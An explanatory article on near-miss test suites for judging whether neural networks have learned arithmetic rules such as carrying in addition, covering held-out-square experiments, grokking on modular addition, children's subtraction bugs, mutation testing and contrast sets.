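# Near-miss test suites for checking whether a neural network has learned an arithmetic rule

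## What an arithmetic test of a neural network involves

The sum of 4999 and 5000 is 9999, and the sum of 4999 and 5001 is 10000. Raising one operand by one changes every digit of the answer. Near-miss test suites consist of problems in which such small differences matter. The input may be close to a familiar case, or a proposed answer may be almost right. Evaluators use these suites on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, not from instructions a programmer wrote. They want to find out whether a network has learned an arithmetic rule such as addition, or only something that resembles it on most inputs.

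### Column addition

The school method of addition starts at the right-hand column and works left. Each column holds a digit a, a digit b and a carry from the column before (0 at the start). The digit to write down is the remainder when a + b + carry is divided by 10, and

next carry = floor((a + b + carry) / 10),

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. Since 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19, the carry is always 0 or 1.

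| Column | 4999 + 5000 | 4999 + 5001 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 9 + 1 + 0 = 10: write 0, carry 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 + 0 = 9: write 9, carry 0 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1 |

In the first sum, every column is one short of a carry. In the second, the extra unit makes the right-hand column carry, and the carry then passes through all the others. A carry chain is a run of adjacent columns through which a carry must pass, and this one is as long as the numbers being added.

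Language models normally write a number from the left, but this method starts from the right. Whether the answer begins with a 9 or a 1 depends on the last digit of the second operand, so a model that answers directly has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

### Why random sums are a weak test

An addition program might decide whether a column receives a carry by looking only at the two columns to its right, and do everything else correctly. It fails only when a column that produces a carry has two columns immediately to its left whose digits each sum to 9. For example, it gives 9000 instead of 10000 for 4999 + 5001. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so the pattern is rare, and the program gets about 99 of every 100 random four-digit sums right. Its carry rule is wrong and fails every time the pattern comes up, but somebody who saw only the score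 would probably conclude that the program can add and occasionally slips.

Real networks show faults of this kind. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports signs that language models from the Gemma and Mistral families look only one column ahead when they write the first digit of a sum. The fault is much harder to catch when a network looks further ahead. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write addition into the weights of small language models without training them. Each of the ten resulting networks answered all 3,000 random sums correctly, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. But the agent noted that addition can fail in all ten when enough adjacent columns each sum to 9, with the required run ranging from 5 to 8 columns depending on the network. By the same calculation as above, a test of that size has roughly a one in four chance of containing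 a run of five, and about a one in 4,000 chance of containing a run of eight. Even then, the addition fails only if a carry enters the run. A perfect score was therefore likely whether or not the networks could add in general.

Random training sums also rarely include a long carry chain, which affects what a network can learn. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) skews its training data for four-digit multiplication so that every number of carries from zero to seven is well represented. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) notes that the chance of a chain as long as the operands falls exponentially with their length, so it uses a separate test set with at least 500 sums for each chain length.

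### Training set, test set and remainders

Researchers adjust a network's weights on one collection of examples, the training set, and keep back another, the test set, until afterwards. They need both because a network with enough weights can store its training examples. A Quanta Magazine (2024) article on networks that learned arithmetic with remainders reports that errors on both sets usually fall for a while, and then errors on the test set start to rise while those on the training set keep falling.

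Arithmetic with remainders is the clearest example because it has so few possible questions. Two numbers are congruent modulo m if they leave the same remainder when divided by m, so 150 and 37 are congruent modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 replaces every sum with its remainder, so 100 + 50 equals 37. Only the numbers 0 to 112 occur, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) divides them into 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. A memorised table that stores only the training questions and their answers answers every training question correctly but scores about 0.9% on the test pairs, no better than picking one of the 113 answers at random.

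So a test set catches a memorised table. It does nothing against the two-column program, which treats seen and unseen sums exactly alike.

How confidently an evaluator can call a test problem unseen depends on how the network was trained. Someone who trains a small network from scratch knows every example that went into it. Jeon (2026), in *Stress Testing Machine Learning at 10^10 Scale*, for example, trained a two-layer network on data generated entirely from a formula. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text whose contents are mostly unknown outside the company, so an outside evaluator cannot tell whether "4999 + 5001 = 10000" was included. This problem remains for short sums, but long operands avoid it because there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a random pair is almost certainly new.

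Large models have also improved quickly, so many published results are out of date. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding random pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Without a code tool, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. In October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested newer models on 220 problems, made up of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The two studies used different prompts and problems, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but it is clearly large. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and looked just like its right ones.

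### How a number reaches the network

A language model receives a number such as 4999 as pieces of text called tokens, rather than as a quantity. A tokeniser, a fixed program that runs before the network, cuts the text into these tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. GPT-5's tokeniser, as Bie and colleagues describe it, cuts a string of digits into threes from the left, and any leftover digits form the last token. Under that scheme 4999 becomes 499 and 9, 5001 becomes 500 and 1, and their sum becomes 100 and 00, so the sum's tokens cover different decimal places from the operands' tokens.

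The way numbers are split into tokens can affect how well a network learns addition. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, give the example 347 + 231 = 578. With digit tokens, the network chooses one of ten digits three times, and training corrects each choice separately. With whole-number tokens, it chooses one of a thousand answers in a single step, and training doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. They trained small, otherwise identical networks on three-digit addition under both schemes. The best digit network got every test sum right, while the best whole-number network got 85.3% right.

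Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the output, and the way their networks learned over time supports this. The final scores fit this explanation less well. Networks that read digits but wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, much closer to the pure digit networks than to those that both read and wrote whole numbers, so the form of the input seems to matter too. Two models with different tokenisers have therefore not really been given the same task, and readers often cannot tell whether the tokenisers differed. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, and 11 stated how the models split up numbers.

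A number can also enter the network as a single value, as in the xVal method, which *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) criticizes for discarding the exact digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) builds one token per number from the 64 bits of a standard floating-point value, the format in which computers usually store decimals. That format is exact for whole numbers up to about 9 × 10^15, but beyond that it skips some of them. Jeon gives the example of numbers near 2 × 10^18, where neighbouring values are 256 apart. A whole number of that size and its successor usually become the same input, so no amount of training can teach a network to tell them apart.

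### Scoring by exact match

Exact match counts an answer as right only if all of it is right. Scoring digit by digit can give a wrong answer a high score. A 100-digit sum with one wrong digit, for example, scores 99%. In the whole-number networks of Baeumel and colleagues, the hundreds digit was right 96.4% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than the full answer.

To test a language model, the grader must first find the answer in the model's reply. Bie and colleagues remove commas, pick out the string of digits closest to the true sum and require an exact match. If the true sum is 1234, then "1,234" passes and "1 234", with a space, fails. A reply that gives 1234 first and 9999 as its final answer also passes. They acknowledge that the rule is lenient. It probably does little harm on random sums, but it could do more on near misses, because a model that gives both 9999 and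 10000 would pass if either were correct.

### Producing an answer and judging one

All the examples so far are computation tasks, in which the network must produce an answer, such as the sum of 4999 and 5001. In a verification task, the network must accept or reject a proposed answer. Jeon's network does this for the rule a² + b² = c². It should accept 5, 12, 13, because 25 + 144 = 169, and reject 5, 12, 14.

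Guessing rarely works when a network must compute an answer, but when it must verify one, accepting everything scores 50% on a balanced set. To avoid rewarding this, *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) presented problems in pairs, one with a correct solution and one with an error such as 5 + 8 = 16, and gave credit only when the model judged both correctly. Four small language models averaged between 60.5% and 99.0%. The lowest and highest scores came from two versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and the higher-scoring version had extra training in mathematics.

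Bertolazzi and colleagues found that these four models judged whether a sum was correct in their middle layers, largely by comparing whether the numbers in the text matched on the surface rather than by working out the sum. The result of the actual sum became fully available only in later layers. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may well work differently. Still, a pass in one form of task is poor evidence about the other, so a suite that contains both has to report them separately.

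### Models that can run code

Many current systems can write a short program, run it and copy out the result. Bie and colleagues tested one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it did far better than the models without a tool. It still made errors, some because it answered without using the tool and others because it miscopied the tool's output. As Mohsenvand puts it, tool use is exact but moves the computation outside the network. A correct 10000 from such a system therefore shows that the model wrote the right expression and copied the output correctly, but not how the network itself would handle the carry. Testing that requires switching the tool off.

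A test may let the network write out its working, in words or digits, before it answers. This still tests the network's own arithmetic, because the network produces the intermediate steps itself, but it is easier than a test that requires the answer immediately.

The test needs inputs that a network would get wrong if it only appeared to follow the rule. These are easy to find for the two-column program, because anyone can read the program, see what it ignores and write down 4999 + 5001. A trained network has no such code to read, so the evaluator has to guess what it might be doing instead of following the rule, then test it on inputs where that guess and the rule would give different answers.

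## Rule, memorised table, neighbouring cases and shortcut

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to read short computer programs one character at a time and write what the programs would print. The network was an LSTM, an older design that carries a memory forward as it reads. One task was plain addition, and the network reached 99% accuracy on sums of two 9-digit numbers. The paper describes two ways to score well without knowing how to add. The network might add each column separately and ignore the carries, or store the answers to all two-digit sums and split longer sums into two-digit blocks. Zaremba and Sutskever admitted that they did not know how far their network's method was from real addition, because their test sums were of the same kind as their training sums.

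About half the columns in a random 9-digit sum receive a carry, so a network that ignored carries would get roughly 56% of the digits right. One that added two-digit blocks without carrying between them would get about 76%. Both fall well short of 99%, but the program that looks only two columns to the right for a carry would get more than 99.5%.

The scoring behind the 99% was also lenient. It counted correct characters rather than correct answers, and Zaremba and Sutskever gave the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one. For 4999 + 5001, the leading 1 of 10000 already reveals the outcome of the whole carry chain, which is the hard part of the sum.

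### Four things a network may have acquired

There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for a network to memorise. A network that answers them well may be using the addition rule, a memorised table, neighbouring cases or a shortcut.

A memorised table gives 95 for 47 + 48 if that question was in the training set. Otherwise the table has no entry for it, and the network's output is a guess.

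Case-based answering means using similar training examples to answer an unseen question. The network might get 95 for 47 + 48 because it has stored 47 + 47 = 94 and 47 + 49 = 96. This works only when the network has stored nearby sums.

A shortcut is a simpler rule that agrees with addition on most ordinary inputs. A crude example is adding the columns separately and dropping the carry from the units. This correctly gives 85 for 42 + 43, but it also gives 85 for 47 + 48, which is 95. It gets 5,500 of the 10,000 sums right.

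The rule is column addition with carries, or any method that always gives the same answers. It gives 95 whatever the training set contained.

| What the network has acquired | Sum in the training set | New sum, close to training sums | New sum, far from any training sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Right | Wrong, except by luck | Wrong, except by luck |
| Case-based answering | Right | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
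| Shortcut that drops carries | Right if the units don't carry | Right if the units don't carry | Right if the units don't carry |
| Rule | Right | Right | Right |

A random test set can't distinguish case-based answering from use of the rule. If 70% of the 10,000 sums go into training, practically every remaining sum has a neighbour in the training set. Many also have their mirror image there, such as 48 + 47 for 47 + 48. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) counts these mirror images for addition modulo 61 with a third of the pairs in training. Between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 test pairs had their mirror in the training set, so a network that memorised its training pairs and ignored the order of the two numbers would get about a third of the test right.

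*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested networks that had to find a given digit of a number below 1,000 after converting it to another base. They got 99.83% right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. The paper concludes that the networks were not just recalling training examples, but says the result doesn't prove they have an algorithm that works without limit.

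### A control with random answers

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, tried to measure how much training memorisation would take. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 127 in binary, using three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs as the training set. In fewer than 50 passes through that set, the network learned to answer seen and unseen sums almost perfectly. Maltoni and Ferrara then kept the questions but replaced every answer with random bits, so that the network could fit the data only by memorising a table. After about 1,000 passes, it got 87.8% of the training answers right, but its accuracy on unseen questions had not improved.

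The control shows that raw storage is slow and difficult for this network, so it is very unlikely to have learned real addition that way. The good score on unseen sums had already ruled out a pure memorised table. The control is much less useful for telling apart a rule, case-based answering and a shortcut, because random answers remove every regularity at once, including both the carry rule and the resemblance between 47 + 47 and 47 + 48. That leaves nothing for case-based answering or a shortcut to use, and either of these would also make real addition much faster to learn than random answers.

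### Removing a square of neighbours

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, went after the neighbours directly. They removed a block of similar questions from the training set, trained the network without them and then asked it those questions. They did this for five tasks:

- addition of two numbers from 0 to 99
- addition modulo 113
- addition of numbers written in base 9
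- the formula a + 2b + 3
- a word problem that gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many chickens and rabbits there are

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, and a version about three times as large. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) both pretrained models on each task. With a random 30% of the questions held out, the models easily reached 100% accuracy on every task.

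The main experiment arranged the questions in a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, and held out a square of them from training. In the addition task, the square covered values of a and b from 40 to 60, or 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 questions. More than 95% of the questions remained for training, and every number in the square still appeared in training questions. The models answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, which shows up as a hole on a map of accuracy.

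GPT-2 got everything right when the square was a smaller one of 11 × 11 questions, where no question is more than six steps from a training question. Accuracy fell as the square grew. Holes also appeared when Hu and colleagues moved the square, when they enlarged the whole grid to 500 × 500 and the square in proportion, and when they added extra copies of training questions to make up for the numbers that the square had made rarer.

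Maltoni and Ferrara had already run a similar test, with a milder result. They held out every pair in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95, a quarter of the total, and accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 93.7%. When they instead held out the same number of pairs with similar patterns of bits, it stayed at 100%. This network therefore seems to have relied on closeness in value rather than similarity of digits. The two can differ, since 63 and 64 are adjacent but differ in every bit (0111111 and 1000000). Still, the middle of the held-out square was 32 steps from any training pair, and a network that relied only on close neighbours would have done far worse than 93.7%. Theirs may have done better because it wrote its answers from the lowest bit upwards, the order in which carries travel.

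Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the addition column by column before answering, a technique called a scratchpad. This greatly improved accuracy for squares of 21 × 21 and larger, and turned the holes into triangles with their long sides along the lines where a column begins to carry. The model got 42 + 43 right and 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, which no training sum contains because every pair of numbers in the forties lies inside the square. In general, the model succeeded when its training data contained every step and failed otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that even with a scratchpad the model was only reproducing what was in its training data.

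### Unit rules

People also add partly from memory. To work out 42 + 57, a person has to know that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 are both 9. Hu and colleagues call facts like these unit rules and use them to define rule-based reasoning. A model follows a rule if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. If covering the set is hard or impossible, the model is answering from cases.

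Taken literally, this definition includes a memorised table. The sums of two numbers below 100 form a finite set of 10,000, and Hu and colleagues' random split put 7,000 of them in the training set. The definition is useful only for tasks too large for any table, such as adding numbers of any length.

It handles the two-digit blocks of Zaremba and Sutskever better. If a network stores all two-digit sums and passes carries correctly from block to block, it is doing exact addition in base 100. This takes 20,000 unit rules, one for each pair of blocks with and without an incoming carry, compared with 200 for ordinary column addition. Both methods give the right answer for numbers of any length. Storing sums is therefore harmless in itself, and the version that Zaremba and Sutskever described fails because it drops the carries.

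GPT-2 with a scratchpad is the most awkward case. It needs at most the same 200 unit rules, so by the definition it should count as following a rule. It failed because leaving out the square removed four of them from the training set: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. A child who had learned the other 196 by heart would also get stuck on 47 + 48. Hu and colleagues say that the training set must always contain what a model needs to learn the rule, and here it arguably did not. In their defence, anyone who understands carrying can work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9, and GPT-2 did not, but that failure is a narrower finding than the absence of a rule.

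The same gap complicates the results without a scratchpad. Any 21 consecutive numbers include a complete run of ten that share a tens digit, so a 21 × 21 square always removes at least one pair of tens digits from training. The 11 × 11 square around 50 removes none, and the hole disappeared there. So for ordinary addition, the effect of the square's size may come partly from missing digit pairs, not just from missing neighbours.

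### Giving the model the rule

Hu and colleagues thought that a scratchpad shows a model the steps of addition without the reasons for them. In their method, rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt includes a short program for column addition, and the model learns to quote each line as it carries it out and update the digits accordingly. They trained models on sums of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Meta's Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of 9-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after scratchpad training. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to get more than 95% of 12-digit sums right. The models always chose the right line of the program, but they sometimes made mistakes in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one.

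These improvements are large, but they measure how well a model carries out a written rule it is given. The removed squares tested a different ability, which is finding the rule in examples. When Hu and colleagues took the program out of the prompt but still made the model quote each line, accuracy hardly changed. Leaving out the quoting reduced it much more. *Beyond Single-Task* (2025) extended the method to 88 tasks and found that training on many rule-following tasks helped models handle longer inputs on new tasks.

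Longer numbers are also distant inputs, but they lie beyond the training range rather than in a gap inside it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested models on sums with one to four more digits than in training. Models that read numbers as plain text were often very accurate at the trained lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond them. Formats that mark each digit's position extended the range, though by very different amounts. The paper does not count this as learning the rule, and it connects the problem to an old philosophical puzzle about which rule a finite set of examples fits.

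### Delayed generalisation on modular addition

The main evidence against Hu and colleagues' general conclusion comes from small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that a network can fit its training set, stay at chance on the test set for a long time, and then reach perfect accuracy on it, which they called grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the time taken to learn the test set divided by the time taken to learn the training set.

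Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks computes its answers. It treats addition as rotation around a circle. Modulo 113, each number a becomes an angle

θ(a) = 2πka / 113,

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the identities

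cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

This gives it the angle of the sum without any carrying. Each possible answer c gets a score that depends on cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)), which is highest when c is congruent to a + b. The network does this for several values of k at once, which makes the right answer stand out more. With k = 1, the sum 100 + 50 is a turn of 100/113 of the circle followed by a turn of 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37.

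According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, this mechanism grows gradually while test accuracy is still low. Accuracy rises suddenly when the mechanism is complete, and the network then loses the components that stored individual answers. In the terms used here, it moves from a memorised table to the rule. Maltoni and Ferrara object that the mechanism is only a numerical approximation and does not carry over to other moduli. That is a fair limit on what the network has learned, but the method is general for the modulus it was trained on.

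The delay is not a reliable sign of either. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained on only 20% of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97, because networks that see a larger share generalise without a delay. Maltoni and Ferrara also saw no delay in binary addition.

Hu and colleagues answered this challenge by leaving a square of pairs out of training in the same kind of setting. They used addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 pairs, and copied the network and training settings from earlier work on these rotation methods. With a random 80% of the pairs in training, the network reaches 100% accuracy. When they trained five networks on about 92% of the pairs, leaving out a square in the middle, holes appeared again.

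This is stronger evidence than the holes in ordinary addition. Each number enters these networks as a single token, so no digit pairs can be missing, and every number still appears in many other sums in the training set. These five networks had not placed all 59 numbers correctly on the circle, because a network that had would have filled the square.

But their failure doesn't show that the networks of Nanda and colleagues lack an algorithm. Removing a square means training a new network, and a different training set may lead to a different method. The experiment shows what training tends to produce when the data have a gap, but researchers had to examine the internals of networks trained on a random split to learn what those networks were doing. Training can produce the rotation method, and whether it does can depend on which examples are in the training set.

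### Whether the holes persist

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition, and it got 30.2% right inside the square, compared with 92% on a random test set. When they fine-tuned the pretrained model instead, accuracy did not clearly drop inside the square. The drop returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. They take this to mean that pretraining had helped the model with familiar digits but had not given it a general ability to find rules. Even with ordinary digits, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 51.5% on 6-digit sums, so it had not fully learned the rule either.

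Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition of numbers below 700, leaving a square with sides of 300 out of the training data. The model got 97.5% right inside the square, compared with 99.98% on a random test set. Because the errors clustered in one area, the researchers count this as case-based answering too, and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. The middle of the square is about 150 steps from the nearest training sum. If case-based answering can rely on cases that far away, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

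Hu and colleagues also found signs of case-based answering when the examples came in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five nearly identical to the question and five random. The similar examples contributed significantly more to the model's improvement. But they tested only 14 sums, all chosen because examples had helped a great deal.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the square experiment with a new architecture, a transformer with sine and cosine functions built into its attention mechanism, the part that combines information from different tokens. They compared a FANformer with about a billion weights to an ordinary transformer of similar size on addition modulo 113 and the formula a + 2b + 3. Both models got nearly all the training questions right. The ordinary transformer's accuracy dropped almost to zero in the middle of the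 square, while FANformer had no obvious hole. So ordinary transformers of that size still had holes in 2025, but the holes are not inevitable.

Dong and colleagues conclude that FANformer has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. The modular addition result could have a simpler explanation, because the designers had already supplied part of the solution by building in sines and cosines, which are exactly what the rotation method needs. The result for a + 2b + 3 is more interesting because that formula has no obvious link to a circle. However, showing no obvious hole is a looser standard than a perfect score.

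Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, shows that transformers can, in at least one setting, do more than copy the answers of neighbouring cases. The task uses a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if it and the cells on either side contain an odd number of ones. Gray hid the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns during training. Changing any one cell flips the output, so the patterns closest to the hidden one all have the opposite output. Small transformers still recovered the hidden output in 8 of 80 runs, and in 47 of 60 when Gray trained longer on the patterns that had failed at first.

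The networks needed indirect evidence to recover the hidden outputs. A wrong value for the hidden pattern spoils later rows, which the networks also had to predict. When Gray trained networks on single steps only, they never recovered the hidden outputs. The successful recoveries disprove the claim that transformers can only copy from similar cases, but they don't show how often transformers do more than copy, or whether they do so in ordinary addition.

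An outside evaluator cannot run the full version of Hu and colleagues' experiment on the largest current models, because it would require removing questions from the companies' original training data. Very long sums are a partial substitute. GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of Mohsenvand's problems, which included such sums. A random sum of 1,000 digits has no close neighbour in any training set, so the model can't have relied on similar whole sums. It could still be using a shortcut that fails on long carry chains, which are rare even in random sums of that length.

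## What makes an input a near miss

To expose a shortcut that fails only on long carry chains, an evaluator needs inputs on which the shortcut and addition disagree. Let R be the target rule and S a rival rule, meaning any other function or condition that fits the examples seen so far. An input x can tell them apart only if

R(x) ≠ S(x).

An input for which R and S give different answers is a discriminating item for R and S. The sum 4999 + 5001 discriminates between addition, which gives 10000, and the program that looks only two columns to the right for a carry, which gives 9000. The sum 4999 + 5000 doesn't, because both give 9999.

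An input may distinguish the correct rule from some alternatives but not others. For example, a program that looks only five columns to the right for carries gets 4999 + 5001 right, and fails only when a carry travels farther, such as in 4999999 + 5000001.

A near miss differs from a correct or familiar case in one small way that matters under the rule, and the evaluator chooses that difference so that a specific rival rule gives the wrong answer. Closeness alone is not enough, because a network that drops carries gets both 42 + 43 and 42 + 44 right. Changing the second number to 48 makes the units column carry, and the network then answers 80 instead of 90.

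### Nearness in value, in digits and in the rule

1999 and 2000 differ by only 1 but have different digits in every place, while 2000 and 9000 differ by 7,000 but in only one digit. An evaluator who only changes numbers by 1 will therefore miss faults that depend on how numbers are written.

A near miss can also keep the same numbers and change the rule. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, a column carries when it reaches 9. The sum 27 + 35 is therefore 63 in base 9, but 62 in base 10. Sums in which no column exceeds 8, such as 42 + 43 = 85, have the same digits in both bases, so they can't show whether a network has switched bases.

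| What is close | Correct case | Near miss | A rival that fails on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 47 + 48 = 95 | 47 + 48 = 96 | Accept any answer of about the right size |
| Written digits | 47 + 48 = 95 | 47 + 48 = 59 | Accept the right digits in any order |
| Rule | 27 + 35 = 62 in base 10 | 27 + 35 = 62 in base 9 | Always use base 10 |

### Changes that the rule ignores

A near miss is an edited input whose right response differs from the original's. An invariance test changes something that the rule ignores, so the right response stays the same. For example, the rule a² + b² = c² accepts 5, 12, 13. Swapping the first two numbers gives 12, 5, 13, which is still valid, so this swap is an invariance test. Swapping the last two is a nearly identical edit, but it produces a near miss: 5, 13, 12 is invalid because 5² + 13² is 194 and 12² is 144.

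A suite needs both invalid near misses and invariance tests built from valid triples. A network that accepts everything passes every invariance test, and only the near misses show that it fails. A network that rejects anything it has not seen before does well on the invalid near misses but wrongly rejects valid triples such as 12, 5, 13.

### Near misses as a way of teaching

The term "near miss" comes from research on how machines might learn concepts. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), used scenes that he compares to children's toy-block constructions. The best-known concept is an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Winston's program builds a description of an arch from one example and then compares it with a near miss, a scene that fails to be an arch for a single reason.

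In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, Winston describes two near misses for an arch. In one, the supporting relations between the blocks are missing, so the program learns that an arch must have them. In the other, the uprights touch, so it learns that they must not. The program learns something definite from each single example, which Winston contrasts with learning from 10,000 trials. This works because each near miss differs from an arch in only one way. If the uprights touched and the top block was also missing, the program could not tell which difference kept the structure from being an arch.

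Winston used near misses to teach, but a single difference is useful in testing for the same reason. When a network handles one case correctly and fails on another that differs in one respect, the evaluator knows where to look for the fault.

### Faulty procedures in children's subtraction

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) similarly treated a pupil's faulty method in school arithmetic as a small change to the correct one, which they called a bug. Their computer model split subtraction into smaller procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and could replace any of these with a faulty version. For 15300 − 9522, which is 5778, different bugs produced about two dozen wrong answers. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 14222, but gets 785 − 342 right because no column needs borrowing.

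Brown and colleagues also describe a pupil who consistently followed a wrong procedure for addition. Whenever a column produced a carry, he wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random.

To train teachers to find such faults, they built a game called BUGGY, in which the computer played a pupil with a hidden bug and the teachers set it problems. One game began with the example 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79 and decided that the pupil was adding the carry back into the column it came from, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. They then had to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their theory gives 51, but the pupil answered 15.

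That answer fits a cruder method, adding up every digit in the problem (2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15). The two methods give the same answers to all three earlier sums (13, 15 and 23), so none of those sums could distinguish them. Brown and colleagues comment that the teachers had chosen problems too similar to the first example.

BUGGY generated a varied set of test problems and tried to keep three for which the bug gave a wrong answer and two for which it gave the right one. Its designers had tried a more targeted routine that looked for discriminating problems, ones that would split the set of possible bugs, but they dropped it because it took too long and the simpler routine worked surprisingly well.

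*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributes a particular bug to a pupil only if the bug predicts the digits of the pupil's wrong answers as well as which problems the pupil gets wrong. This standard is useful for networks too. An answer of 9000 to 4999 + 5001 is much better evidence of a two-column carry rule than an answer of 10001, although exact-match scoring marks both wrong.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the bugs. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer systems for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children analysed. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) says that hand-written lists don't extend to new procedures or unfamiliar misconceptions. Feldman, Cho and colleagues instead infer the faulty procedure from a pupil's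 answers. The problem is probably worse for networks, since teachers have had far longer to learn how children go wrong than researchers have had to learn how networks do.

### Mutation testing

Software testers can read the program they are testing, and want to know whether their tests would reveal a mistake in it. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. In mutation testing, the tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these mutants give a wrong answer on at least one test.

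Column addition carries when a column's total is at least 10. One mutant of this rule might carry only when the total is more than 10, and another whenever it is at least 9. The sum 36 + 48 detects neither, even though it includes a carry. The first mutant gives 9990 for 4999 + 5001, and the second gives 10009 for 4999 + 5000, so this pair of near misses detects both. A tester can score any suite this way before giving it to a network, and any mutant the suite misses shows what kind of item to add.

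It is less clear how much we can learn about a network from a good score. Mutation testing assumes that a faulty program is nearly right, so Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, limit their claims about what test data can establish to programs that are not "pathological". That assumption is reasonable for a competent programmer's work, but a trained network may use a method quite unlike column addition, such as the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found, and its faults needn't resemble small edits to column addition.

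### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) brought near misses into the testing of language models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They worried that ordinary test sets have the same gaps as the training data, so a model can score well with a simple trick. To address this, they take a test example and make small changes that usually alter the right answer. One example is a sentence saying that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false.

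The original example and its altered versions lie on both sides of a decision boundary, which separates inputs that should get different answers. Gardner and colleagues credit a model with contrast consistency only if it answers every item in a contrast set correctly. They built these sets for ten existing datasets, and the models did markedly worse on them, by as much as 25% in some cases.

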